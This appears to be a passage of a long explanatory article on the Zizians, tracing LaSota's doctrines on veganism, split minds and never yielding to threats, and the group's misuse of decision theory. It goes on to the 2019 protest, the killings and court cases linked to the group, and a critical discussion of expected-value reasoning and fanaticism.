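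Mojave counted at least nine people around LaSota who endorsed her ideas. According to the guide, she encouraged potential recruits to live on her boat and distance themselves from partners, relatives and friends who might hold them back. Several members were transgender, including all four of the people arrested in 2019. Commenters in the 2025 thread gave mundane explanations for this. They said that people befriend others like themselves, and that LaSota had met many of the members through queer rationalist chat groups. The pool of transgender rationalists was also fairly large, since about 10 per cent of respondents to a large LessWrong survey were transgender or non-binary. Brennan adds that transgender people are more likely to have lost their families' support, and that a group that accepts them can feel like a refuge. The boat would also have housed anyone who had nowhere to live.

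### Animals, and who counts as good

LaSota was already vegan when she learned about AI risk, and her first question about superintelligent machines was how to make them benefit all sentient life. In *Net Negative* she describes herself as almost the only person with any influence on the future who held this value. She called meat-eaters "flesh-eating monsters" and feared she would absorb their values if she came to think of them as her own group. Asked what she would do in a perfect future, she imagined walking through a meadow without worrying about stepping on insects, and mourning every animal she had seen suffer.

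This put her in conflict with MIRI, which hoped to build AI that shared human values. Most humans are content to eat animals, and LaSota thought an AI that faithfully shared their values could spread animal suffering beyond Earth. Some philosophers have a similar worry, and people can hold it without hating anyone. But LaSota also concluded that researchers who succeeded on MIRI's terms might be building a hell. According to Mojave, she supported "Nuremberg Trials," to be held after superintelligence arrived, to punish people for eating meat.

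(Mojave traces these ethics to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. That is only half right. LaSota admired Bentham for predicting that moral concern would spread to animals, but she rejected his view that pleasure is all that matters.)

LaSota's theory of the mind explained why so few people agreed with her. She held that each person has a "core", which contains the values they would sacrifice everything else for, surrounded by a "structure" of habits, skills and identity. She thought most people have "non-good" cores and care fully only about their own survival and their offspring, while a few have good cores and care about every sentient being. She guessed that cores were "hardly mutable at all", so argument could change what people did and said but very rarely their deepest values.

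The commenter who quotes this line thinks it was essential to what followed. Most vegans believe that people who eat meat are behaving badly and might stop. If meat-eaters are evil at the core and can't change, there is much less reason to be patient with them. One self-described Zizian disagreed, telling an interviewer and writing elsewhere that anybody could choose to stop being evil. That is a much gentler doctrine than LaSota's, because it allows that people can change.

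### Two people in one head

LaSota also believed that each half of the brain is a separate person with its own core, and sometimes its own gender. So a person could have two good halves, one or none. Mojave gives the proportions, which nobody had measured, as 0.25 per cent, 5 per cent and about 95 per cent. If each half independently had a 5 per cent chance of being good, 0.25 per cent of people would have two good halves, but nearly 10 per cent, not 5, would have exactly one.

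According to Mojave, LaSota believed she was "double good" and told almost everyone she recruited that they were "single good". A commenter in the 2025 thread points out that, under this theory, a single-good follower's disagreement with LaSota must come from the follower's bad half, and the remedy is to side with the good half, which agrees with her. People at Leverage had faced the same difficulty when colleagues thought they carried mental objects.

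The anatomy doesn't support the theory. The two hemispheres do some processing separately, but people who experience several identities can have more than two, and each identity can use both hands. Members nevertheless thought they could meet their two halves one at a time by letting half the brain sleep while the other stayed awake. A simpler explanation for what they experienced is that a very tired person who expects to discover a second self, and has a companion who expects it too, is likely to find one. The experience would then seem to confirm the theory that created the expectation.

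Taylor recalls that LaSota and her friends were trying to "jailbreak" themselves and one another, so that they acted from their own values without the restraints society had taught them. LaSota took her imagery from the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, and wore dark robes. In the comments on *A community alert about Ziz*, a 2023 LessWrong post, one reader quoted her advice to "never do the right thing because it's the right thing" as proof that she was openly evil. Another reader thought LaSota meant that society's idea of goodness is corrupt and that people should free themselves from it. He considered the first reading dangerous because someone who expected a cartoon villain might find the blog more reasonable than its reputation and go on to take the rest too seriously.

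The appeal of discarding ordinary morality is easy to see. Abolitionists had to ignore what their neighbours thought was decent, and LaSota told people at the workshop that she didn't think she would have been a Nazi if she had been born in Nazi Germany. But ordinary morality also includes rules against hurting people who are in the way, and someone who discards all of it at once has to rebuild those rules from her own reasoning.

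### Never yielding to a threat

LaSota's best-known doctrine is that one should never surrender. Suppose that a person loses 10, in money or trouble, by giving in to a threat, and 100 by fighting. A woman who always gives in is an easy target, so people threaten her at every opportunity and she loses 10 each time. Her sister is known to always fight, and because fighting is unpleasant for the other side too, people threaten her on only 5 of every 100 occasions. The sister loses 100 in each fight but an average of only 5 per occasion (0.05 × 100), half as much as the woman who gives in.

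The argument is sound, and it explains why some governments refuse to pay ransoms. With these costs, refusing is better than yielding if it reduces the threats to fewer than 10 in 100. So the choice depends on how strongly other people respond to the policy.

Some people don't respond to the stubborn sister's reputation, because they have never heard of it or would do the same thing anyway. She loses 100 every time she faces one of them, ten times what she would lose by giving in. If nine in ten opponents respond to her reputation, her average loss is 14.5 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100), which is worse than the 10 she would lose by always yielding. She comes out ahead only if at least about 95 in 100 respond.

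Police officers are a clear example of opponents who don't. An officer answering an emergency call doesn't know the person's theory of threats. If he did, he would still have to arrest them, and would probably bring more colleagues. Mojave's main objection to the doctrine is that LaSota applied it without asking who was stronger. The loss from fighting is not fixed at 100, and against armed police it can be a long prison sentence or death. If it is 1,000, the stubborn sister loses 50 on average even if her reputation works as well as before.

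A landlord who sues for unpaid rent is a slightly different case, because he may know his tenant well. But he wants the money whether or not she is stubborn, and a court can rule against a tenant who refuses to take part. The officers who carry out an eviction have no stake in the quarrel and can't settle it by backing down. If the landlord becomes afraid of her, he may go to court sooner.

Mass movements can change institutions in the long run, since police sometimes stop enforcing a law that too many people defy. A defender of the doctrine could cite this, but it does little to justify resistance by a circle of about nine people, each of whom would suffer the full consequences of fighting while making hardly any difference to how the police behave.

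LaSota applied the idea to everyday quarrels. On her blog she describes a dispute with a housemate who, by her account, was abusive and trying to drive her out. She felt obliged not to let him benefit from aggression, and after moving out she considered going back in the middle of the night to wreck his car's engine.

### What LaSota took from decision theory

The doctrine borrows from a branch of decision theory that most academics do not accept. Much of the field concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, which compares only the effects of each choice, recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But people who take only the second box nearly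 always leave with $1 million.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should think of itself as a computation that the predictor has also modelled, and choose as if deciding what that computation does everywhere. Such an agent takes one box. He and Soares later developed a version called functional decision theory, which also advises an agent to refuse to pay a blackmailer who can predict its choice. The reasoning is the same as for the stubborn sister, since a blackmailer has no reason to threaten an agent who would never pay.

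Academic philosophers have been sceptical. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a variant in which the boxes are open and you can see the million dollars. The theory treats what you see as irrelevant, because its advice depends on what the box would contain if the theory gave different advice. Working that out means supposing that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and it is unclear how to determine what would follow. *Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who likes the rationalists, reports that nearly all sympathetic colleagues share the complaint that rationalists make many philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. The proponents' names for their theories were also unsettled. A participant in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains that "updateless decision theory", a close relative of functional decision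 theory, had come to mean several very different things.

A puzzle LaSota devised shows how far she followed this line of thought. An emperor who can read faces with 99 per cent accuracy likes to watch his bear chase people. If you ran, you would have a one-in-four chance of escaping. You shout that you will stand still, which would spoil his fun. He looks at you, says that you won't, adds that he would have let you go if it had been true, and releases the bear. LaSota's answer is that you should stand still, even though the bear is already coming and anyone who stands still now will certainly die. People who really would stand still survive 99 times in 100, because the emperor spares them, while people who would run survive only about 26 times in 100.

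Philosophers can reasonably disagree about the bear, but LaSota's advice to resist everyone is much harder to defend, even for someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. That theory recommends refusal only when the other side's behaviour depends on a prediction of one's own. Otherwise, it agrees with causal decision theory that giving in is the less harmful option, so a follower of the theory would give her name to a sheriff's deputy.

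Rationalists said much the same once the violence had begun. One commenter under *A community alert about Ziz* thought LaSota had misread decision theory as "retaliate aggressively all the time". Another called this unfair and said LaSota's position was that retaliation can be right even when it makes matters worse, provided people can predict it well enough to avoid provoking it. A third said that anyone who thinks an exotic decision theory requires ordinary people to behave radically differently has usually misunderstood the theory. In the 2025 thread, a commenter rejected the claim that LaSota had "done the math", writing that the theories are not fully formalised and that nobody could carry out the calculations that have been formalised.

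### The protest at Westminster Woods

On 15 November 2019, CFAR was about to hold a reunion for workshop alumni at Westminster Woods, a camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. One community member recalls that LaSota had bought a ticket but that CFAR refunded it and told her not to come. She arrived with three associates. According to the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office's *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019), they blocked both entrances with a small bus and a box truck. They wore black hooded robes, gloves and the Guy Fawkes masks associated with the hacker group Anonymous. One had pepper spray and two had walkie-talkies.

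SFist's *Four People in Guy Fawkes Masks Scare Sonoma Retreat* (2019) describes children at the camp on a ropes course when the protesters appeared. In a LessWrong discussion of LaSota's post *My journey to the dark side*, somebody who was driving to the reunion says the children were a class of fifth graders, aged about ten or eleven, who had been using the site before CFAR. About a hundred people on their way there received an email telling them to stay away because police were searching the area for bombs.

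Somebody had reported a person with a gun. Deputies found the protesters, who shouted, resisted and would not fully identify themselves. A SWAT team took about 36 people who had been sheltering in place to safety in an armoured vehicle, and roughly 50 people left the site in all. Officers found no gun and no explosives. After about four hours it was over. The Sheriff's Office announced that it had arrested the four on felony charges of child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy, along with lesser charges that included resisting arrest and trespassing. (Mojave mentions five masked protesters. The fifth person whom deputies detained was an unmasked man who said he was a reporter, and they released him.)

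The protesters had brought flyers that included the warning "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it", which Mojave thinks was aimed at AI researchers who are not vegans. Mojave also guesses that the protesters screamed at the police because they believed in never surrendering. If so, the incident illustrates the doctrine's weakness. The deputies had come because someone reported a gun near children, so a reputation for stubbornness could not have kept them away, and resisting only added a charge.

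Some people thought the police had overreacted. Taylor writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the protesters had taken unnecessary risks, but that the SWAT team and the prospect of long jail terms made her worry about what might happen to other critics of the two nonprofits. She had first heard that someone close to CFAR had reported the gun, but she says that the camp's administrators called the police and that a CFAR executive had called them about the group on an earlier occasion.

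### Two suicides

Two long-time LessWrong contributors whom Taylor connects with the circle died by suicide, the second in 2020. She associates both deaths with scrupulosity and attempts at mental self-improvement. LaSota told her about the first only after making her promise secrecy, because the account involved the theory of two people in one brain, which LaSota regarded as an infohazard. Years later Taylor realised that the idea of an infohazard had been used to hide the circumstances of a death. The secrecy also kept other people who were trying the theory from learning about its risks.

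How much the circle contributed is uncertain. Mojave's guide, relying on an unnamed source, puts much of the blame on LaSota. But Taylor later added a correction that the first person had been in Poland at the time, not with LaSota. A commenter who had read all of that person's writing thought the person already had a harsh habit of suppressing emotions to save the world before the two met.

### Did the ideas cause the violence?

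Brennan has no doubt that the Zizians' beliefs drove the violence that came later. Brennan thinks they fought their landlord and the police "because they believed an obscure version of decision theory", and that they had argued for it seriously and coherently years before anyone was hurt. Academics who study abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as an excuse, and look for the real cause in isolation, exhaustion or a manipulative leader. But one man now accused of murder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she would have had little chance to control him.

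That last point is the best evidence for Brennan's view, but it is limited. Nearly all of the blog's many readers harmed nobody, and no former member has described whether people in the group doubted the doctrine or who talked them out of their doubts.

Isolation and lack of sleep probably mattered too. According to several people Brennan spoke to, the clearest clue that a friend had joined the Zizians was a silence online lasting some months. Brennan suspects that isolation made the beliefs seem more plausible and that the sleep practices made members less able to reason about them. These explanations are largely compatible with Brennan's main explanation. Cults have often kept recruits short of sleep by giving them too much to do, as one LessWrong commenter observed, but the Zizians chose to go without it because of their beliefs about the brain.

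Another explanation puts less weight on decision theory. According to a commenter in the 2025 thread, a podcast guest argued that the group took radical veganism and left-wing anarchism seriously, and that both can make most of society look like an enemy. A reply objected that very few committed vegans or anarchists ever kill anyone, so there must have been another cause. Others mentioned the Red Army Faction and the Weather Underground, left-wing groups of the 1970s that were violent without any influence from decision theory. But veganism doesn't easily explain the Zizians' choice of targets. A commenter noted in 2023 that none of the people they had allegedly attacked worked in factory farming. Veganism and anarchism may have led the group to see others as enemies, while the rule about never yielding turned disputes with a landlord or a police officer into deadly fights.

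One of Brennan's interviewees blamed the stakes. If every action may affect the fate of the universe, he said, small things start to seem very important, and big things no longer stand out from them. A gunfight with the police might then feel no more exceptional than an argument about who washed the dishes.

People who had known members were often astonished. One said that a man under police investigation had been sensitive, serious and caring. Another said that a member who died in a shootout had been a nonviolent nerd, and asked how to notice if a friend were beginning to change in the same way.

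Some warnings came early. In the guide written after the protest, Mojave plainly told readers not to join and said that LaSota was particularly interested in AI risk researchers. In February 2023, after a landlord had been badly wounded and a member's parents had died, an anonymous writer published *A community alert about Ziz*. The writer said that LaSota had repeatedly called for the deaths of many classes of people and seemed to have faked her own death the previous year. The writer asked readers to take precautions and report even minor information, but also to consider what to do if their best guesses turned out to be wrong.

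LessWrong readers gave the alert many votes, though one was surprised by how little discussion it got. When the forum later reviewed its best posts of 2023, a reviewer praised the alert but advised against including it, since people would have little reason to read it in 2025 unless LaSota got back in the news. After the shootout with the border patrol in January 2025, somebody replied that the alert was "unfortunately, relevant again".

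## The Zizians: the deaths and the court cases

Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025 in four violent incidents that the authorities link to the Zizians, according to *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press (AP) report from February 2026 in The Independent. At that time, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. Later reports describe new charges and further delays, but no verdicts.

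| Date | Place | Who died | Who faces a murder charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2022 | Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
| 31 December 2022 | Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, a member's parents | Michelle Zajko |
| 17 January 2025 | Vallejo, California | Curtis Lind, a landlord | Maximilian Snyder |
| 20 January 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut |
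| 20 January 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group | Nobody |

Some writers give a total of eight. Andy Ngo (2026), a journalist who is openly hostile to the group, refers to "eight violent deaths" without listing them. He may be adding the suicides of two people whom Taylor connects with the circle. If so, the larger figure combines killings with deaths that have led to no criminal charge.

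### The attack on Curtis Lind

Lind, who was about 80, rented out space on a lot in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco, where several people from LaSota's circle lived in box trucks. The fullest account of what happened is Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), which draws on court records. The tenants had not paid their rent and were two days from eviction. Prosecutors allege that on the morning of 13 November 2022 Dao asked Lind to help with a water leak, that Dao and Borhanian then stabbed him repeatedly, and that Leatham put a sword through his chest. Lind shot Leatham, who survived, and Borhanian, who died.

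Lind lost part of his sight. Documents that Open Vallejo obtained indicate that LaSota had also lived on the property. PhillyVoice (2026), a Philadelphia news site, writes that she was reportedly at the scene. Prosecutors have not charged her over the attack.

Dao and Leatham are charged with attempted murder, aggravated mayhem and the murder of their friend Borhanian. Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, and prosecutors accept that he did so in self-defence. For the murder charge, prosecutors are presumably relying on a California rule that lets courts hold attackers responsible when they provoke their victim into killing somebody, even one of the attackers.

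The case has made little progress. In April 2025 a judge suspended the proceedings against Dao over doubts about mental competency, the ability to understand the case and help with the defence (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025). Dao's lawyer told the AP in February 2026 that his client was not guilty and that the competency hearings were still delaying the case. Both defendants are now tentatively due to stand trial in January 2027 (Ngo, *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again*). Earlier trial dates have been postponed several times.

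### The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko

Seven weeks after the attack on Lind, somebody shot Richard Zajko, 72, and Rita Zajko, 69, in their home near Philadelphia. Their only child, Michelle, lived in Vermont and had fallen out with them. PhillyVoice reports that she began associating with LaSota that year.

Police questioned her in Vermont about a week later. A week after that, they detained her at a hotel outside Philadelphia while they carried out a search warrant, then let her go. According to *Federal prosecutors charge alleged Zizian over firearm purchase* (Keays and D'Auria, 2025), she walked out of the police barracks without waiting for her car, which had about $40,000 in cash inside. Police charged LaSota, who was staying at the same hotel, with obstructing the investigation and disorderly conduct. LaSota spent several months in jail. After a judge lowered her bail, she left custody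 and missed her court dates.

For three and a half years prosecutors charged nobody with the killings. Then, on 24 June 2026, Tanner Rouse, the county's district attorney, announced charges of murder, conspiracy and burglary against Michelle Zajko. According to Rouse's account, in an AP report carried by the radio station WTOP, the day of the killings was Zajko's birthday, and she did not answer a text message from her mother apologising for the rift. A few hours later a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!" Detectives could not make out that word until federal officials enhanced the sound, according to PhillyVoice. Rouse says Zajko was one of at least two people who got out of the car. Two people left the house nine minutes later.

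*Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to Rouse, tests linked evidence from the house to shell casings in the backyard of Zajko's Vermont home. He said investigators also found a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong in the killing, such as leaving the casings behind. If the list is what Rouse says it is, it is the most damaging item of physical evidence, because an innocent person would have little reason to write it. But the public knows of it only from his press conference, where he conceded that "we don't have a smoking gun". Police have never found the weapon, and reports differ on when Zajko allegedly bought it. ABC News says she bought it about a year before the deaths, while PhillyVoice says she bought it in the weeks leading up to them. A purchase that close to the deaths would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

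Zajko denies all the accusations against her. "I didn't murder my parents," she wrote in an open letter in April 2025, and in court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Someone would then have to have removed the gun afterwards.

### Four days in January 2025

Lind was due to testify against Dao and Leatham in April 2025, and prosecutors described him as the only eyewitness. On 17 January, somebody stabbed the 82-year-old to death outside his property. A week later, police in Redding, in northern California, arrested Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old who had studied computer science at Oxford.

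KTVU's *Vallejo murder suspect linked to woman charged in killing* quotes the complaint, in which prosecutors allege that the killer acted "for the purpose of preventing his testimony in a criminal proceeding", or to retaliate for it. They also allege that Snyder lay in wait. Either allegation, if proved, would make him eligible for the death penalty, although California's governor has halted executions since 2019. Hopkins (2025) reported for Open Vallejo that Snyder pleaded not guilty on 26 March 2025. The judge ordered both sides not to release evidence, so very little of the case against him is public. He was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

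Two months before Lind died, Snyder had applied for a marriage licence in Washington State with Teresa Youngblut, who was 21 and had gone to the same private high school in Seattle. By the middle of January, Youngblut was across the country with Felix Bauckholt, a German who had worked in algorithmic trading in New York. A friend told Open Vallejo that Bauckholt had shown an idle, philosophical interest in Zizian ideas, then cut off friends and disappeared from the internet in the autumn of 2023.

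*Affidavit details events leading to the death of Border Patrol agent* (McQuiston, 2025) reproduces at length an FBI agent's affidavit, which gives the official account of the shoot-out. On 14 January a hotel employee in northern Vermont called the police because Youngblut and Bauckholt had arrived in black tactical clothing and Youngblut seemed to be carrying a gun. Investigators watched them on and off for the next six days. On 20 January they saw Bauckholt sitting in a car outside a Walmart, wrapping objects in aluminium foil. X-rays later suggested the objects were phones.

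At about 3 pm a Border Patrol agent stopped their car on Interstate 91 because a government database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Agents told investigators that Youngblut got out and fired without warning, that Bauckholt then tried to draw a gun, and that at least one agent shot at them both. Bauckholt and Maland, who was 44, died. Youngblut survived a gunshot wound. Cartridge cases at the scene suggested that Youngblut fired at least twice and the agents at least seven times.

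Her lawyers dispute how the stop unfolded. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a July 2026 motion in which Steven Barth, a federal public defender, wrote that agents already knew the visa was valid. He wrote that more than thirty minutes into the stop, they decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and that the shooting followed. That timing conflicts with the affidavit, which puts the stop at about 3 pm and the reports of gunfire at or before about 3:15.

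Barth added that investigators interviewed the agents only after a delay and with lawyers present, and that the government had failed to preserve records it had promised to keep. In NEPM's account of the motion, Barth does not deny that Youngblut fired. But the claim that she fired without warning comes from agents who had just shot two people, so the communications and surveillance records Barth wants could be very important.

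Prosecutors first charged Youngblut only with assault and firearms offences. In August 2025 a grand jury indicted her for murdering Maland and assaulting two other agents, according to the Justice Department's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*. Attorney General Pamela Bondi directed prosecutors to seek the death penalty. An AP report published by The Independent, *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, linked this to the Trump administration's push for more federal executions. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty.

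Her case then stalled while the government shared evidence with the defence. On 28 September 2026, at the first hearing in more than a year, Judge Christina Reiss said she was no longer willing to leave that process unsupervised. She told the lawyers to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions, saying, "If you can't do it, I'll do it" (Keays, 2026). She set the next hearing for 23 November.

### The Maryland arrests

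Federal prosecutors allege that Michelle Zajko bought both of the pair's guns, along with a third pistol, from a Vermont shop in February 2024, using the address of a house she had left a year earlier. Number-plate cameras in New York State recorded Bauckholt's car heading north the day before the purchase and south two days after it. Keays and D'Auria point out that the charging documents do not explain how the guns got from Zajko to the pair. She is charged with lying to the dealer, although some reports say the charge is supplying the murder weapon. By February 2026 the case had gone no further than the original complaint.

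LaSota had been missing for two years when police found her. In February 2025 a landowner near Frostburg, in western Maryland, came across her and Zajko, who were living in box trucks with a third associate, Daniel Blank. They asked to stay, and he gave them until the next morning. After talking to his wife, he called the state police. A dispatcher had told the trooper who took the case, Brandon Jeffries, about an AP article, published the day before, on the six deaths. Jeffries told the landowner to search online for "Zizians".

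Jeffries later testified that LaSota said the three were willing to leave, but they refused to identify themselves, as the protesters at Westminster Woods had. Officers arrested all three on 16 February. LaSota and Zajko were wearing belts of ammunition, and Zajko had a handgun in her waistband.

Maryland charged them with trespassing, hindering an officer, and gun and drug offences, including possession of LSD with intent to distribute. Zajko has claimed that the authorities arrested them to prevent them from exonerating Youngblut. This is hard to reconcile with the trooper's testimony that a landowner's call brought the police to the trucks. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that defence lawyers accused Maryland's prosecutors of stalling while federal investigators built cases elsewhere, which the local prosecutor vehemently denied. That accusation has more merit than Zajko's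 claim, but the defence caused some of the delay too. The trial moved from February to June 2026 after Zajko dismissed her lawyer, represented herself for a while and hired another. Ngo reports that the state suspended the cases that August and that Blank is free.

LaSota also faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty and asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing that it violates her right to bear arms. In March 2026 the case stopped over questions about her competency. According to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026), her lawyer at the time told the judge that she could not follow the proceedings, equated being a fugitive with being transgender, and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring.

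On 12 November 2026, LaSota won permission to act as her own lawyer (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Judge James Bredar told her she was making a big mistake. She replied that it was necessary, and said that mistreatment in detention was making it almost impossible to prepare. Courts cannot let an incompetent defendant give up a lawyer, so Bredar has presumably found her competent. Ngo gives the trial date as 8 March 2027. The maximum sentence is fifteen years, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report based on The Banner's coverage.

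### Leadership, planning and motive

Police and prosecutors describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader, but they have not charged her with any of the killings. In court filings, her lawyers have repeated her denial that the group is a cult. The federal jury must decide whether she was an armed fugitive, which it can do without hearing whether anyone took orders from her.

The cases have people in common. The man accused of killing Lind had planned to marry the woman accused of killing Maland, and her gun came from a woman accused of killing her own parents. Prosecutors cited such connections early on, in a motion to keep Youngblut in jail partly because of her "itinerary and associations" (Vermont Public, 2025). These links are good evidence that the defendants moved in one small circle. A leader might have directed it, but friends who shared guns, money and a distrust of the police could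 have had the same links without one. The conspiracy charge in Pennsylvania comes closest to an allegation of joint planning, and Rouse says he does not yet know who Zajko's accomplices were.

Evidence of preparation is clearest in the Pennsylvania case, where Rouse alleges that Zajko fired practice rounds in her backyard and left her phone in Vermont to hide her movements. The attacks on Lind also look planned if prosecutors are right about the water leak and the lying in wait. In Vermont, the pair's car contained a ballistic helmet, a night-vision device, two radios, 48 rounds of ammunition and used shooting targets, so they were ready for a fight. But the Border Patrol chose when and where to stop them, which makes a planned attack on Maland unlikely. They may have decided in advance never to submit to the police, which would follow from LaSota's doctrine on threats, though no prosecutor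 is known to have argued this.

Prosecutors have offered a motive for only some of the violence. The motive they offer in Vallejo is practical, as the tenants faced eviction in November 2022 and Lind was about to testify a little over two years later. In Pennsylvania there was a family quarrel, which PhillyVoice attributes to disagreements over Zajko's lifestyle, but Rouse said he could not "figure out what led to this point". Neither the FBI affidavit nor the Justice Department's announcement includes a motive for the shooting of Maland.

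Nothing reported from the court filings ties the violence to beliefs about AI. News reports mention AI as part of the group's background, usually alongside veganism and gender identity, and Courthouse News has called the Zizians an "anti-AI group". As far as is known, none of the dead worked on AI safety or for an AI company. Snyder is the defendant with the clearest connection to the field, since he won $11,000 in an AI research competition in 2023, but prosecutors accuse him of silencing a witness.

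This is only weak evidence that the beliefs played no part, because prosecutors rarely have to prove motive and might prefer one that jurors will easily understand. If the beliefs come up in court at all, it will most likely be in Vermont. Jurors who convict someone in a federal death penalty case hear about the defendant's life and character before deciding the sentence, and the judge expects the evidence at that stage to include material from investigations in other states. FBI agents also found what appeared to be a journal with Youngblut's identity documents in the car. They have not disclosed its contents.

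## How extreme stakes distort a group's reasoning, and what can check it

Court cases can establish who fired a gun, but they explain little about how people who want to save humanity come to harm one another, because much of that harm happened in ordinary conversations that never involved the police. Five habits of reasoning recur in accounts of these groups, and each starts from a sensible thought.

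### A chance in a million

Suppose ten people spend a year on a project they believe will raise humanity's odds of survival by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the project's expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability) is 8,000 lives saved. The figure is far larger if people who haven't been born yet count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of that is ten billion lives.

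Suppose one of the ten stops sleeping and begins to have panic attacks. Three months' rest would reduce the project's work that year by a fortieth. The group would count that as 200 lives lost if it considers only people alive today, and 250 million if it includes future people. Even colleagues who are fond of her may conclude that she should keep working, and she may conclude it before they do. Brent Dill's followers at Black Lotus used much the same calculation to justify exhausting themselves over his depression.

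The one in a million is a guess, like the one in a thousand that persuaded Mike Blume, and the project could lower humanity's odds instead of raising them. If a gain and a loss are equally likely and equally large, the expected benefit is zero, and her breakdown is the only effect anyone can be sure of.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that people trying to make AI safe have already made this mistake on a large scale. Alignment researchers helped develop a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly as a step towards supervising more powerful systems. Ngo says the method was important to ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into the technology those researchers feared. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. Ngo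 is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do a calculation that large. If researchers who were there can't settle whether such influential work helped or harmed, a small group sharing a house has little hope of settling the same question about its own work.

He adds that people can easily invent reasons why their own work makes a difference, since the future could go in so many ways and they can focus on the convenient ones. He compares such arguments to an offer to invest your money in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts.

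The highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that miss by a random amount, typically about 1 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With a hundred worthless options, it would average about 2.5. Someone who compares dozens of causes and chooses the one with the highest estimate has probably chosen one of the most exaggerated estimates.

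The usual remedy is to pull every estimate towards what is typical for such projects, and to pull harder when the estimates are noisy. A statistician who had published a similar correction returned to the subject in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), after a reader sent him an essay on how it applies to choosing a good cause. If the noise is ten times as large as the real differences between projects, an estimate should shrink to about a hundredth of its size. But a hundredth of ten billion lives is still a hundred million, so the correction gives a total of ordinary size only if people also accept that the error in an astronomical estimate may be astronomical too.

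The estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is doubtful too. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity can last for Bostrom's billion years only if it survives every later century. To have even one chance in a hundred million of doing so, it would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent and humanity survived this century, it could expect to complete about five centuries in all, with five billion lives in Bostrom's scenario. A millionth of that is 5,000 lives, compared with ten billion in the original calculation.

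The larger figure can be defended by assuming that the danger is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. Many rationalists believe something like this because they expect a well-designed superintelligent machine to protect humanity from later dangers. They could be right, but the ten billion then depends on a forecast about every future century as well as on the guess about the project.

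### Fanaticism

Perhaps people should not multiply stakes by probabilities at all when the probabilities are this small. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that any guaranteed benefit is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000. She can buy bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund speculative physics research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the far future. Expected value favours the physics, although the research will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person she could have saved will die. Wilkinson, like most people, finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but still defends fanaticism.

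*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) includes a story that helps to explain how extreme stakes distort reasoning. God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten years and works 999 times in 1,000. He keeps offering new tickets, each worth ten times as many years as the last, with a probability of working only 0.1 per cent lower. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket is plainly worse than the first.

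Beckstead and Thomas prove that only three responses are possible. The first, which they call reckless, is to accept the last ticket. The second, which they call timid, is to refuse some trade along the way, and so let a tiny increase in risk outweigh any gain, however large. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timidity has odd results, though it seems the natural choice. The simplest way to be timid is to assume a limit to how good the world can be. The value of an extra billion happy lives then depends on how near the world already is to that limit, so whether to fund the physics could depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind two such arguments are also inconsistent with fanaticism. According to a summary of his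 *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position, in which neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be the better option.

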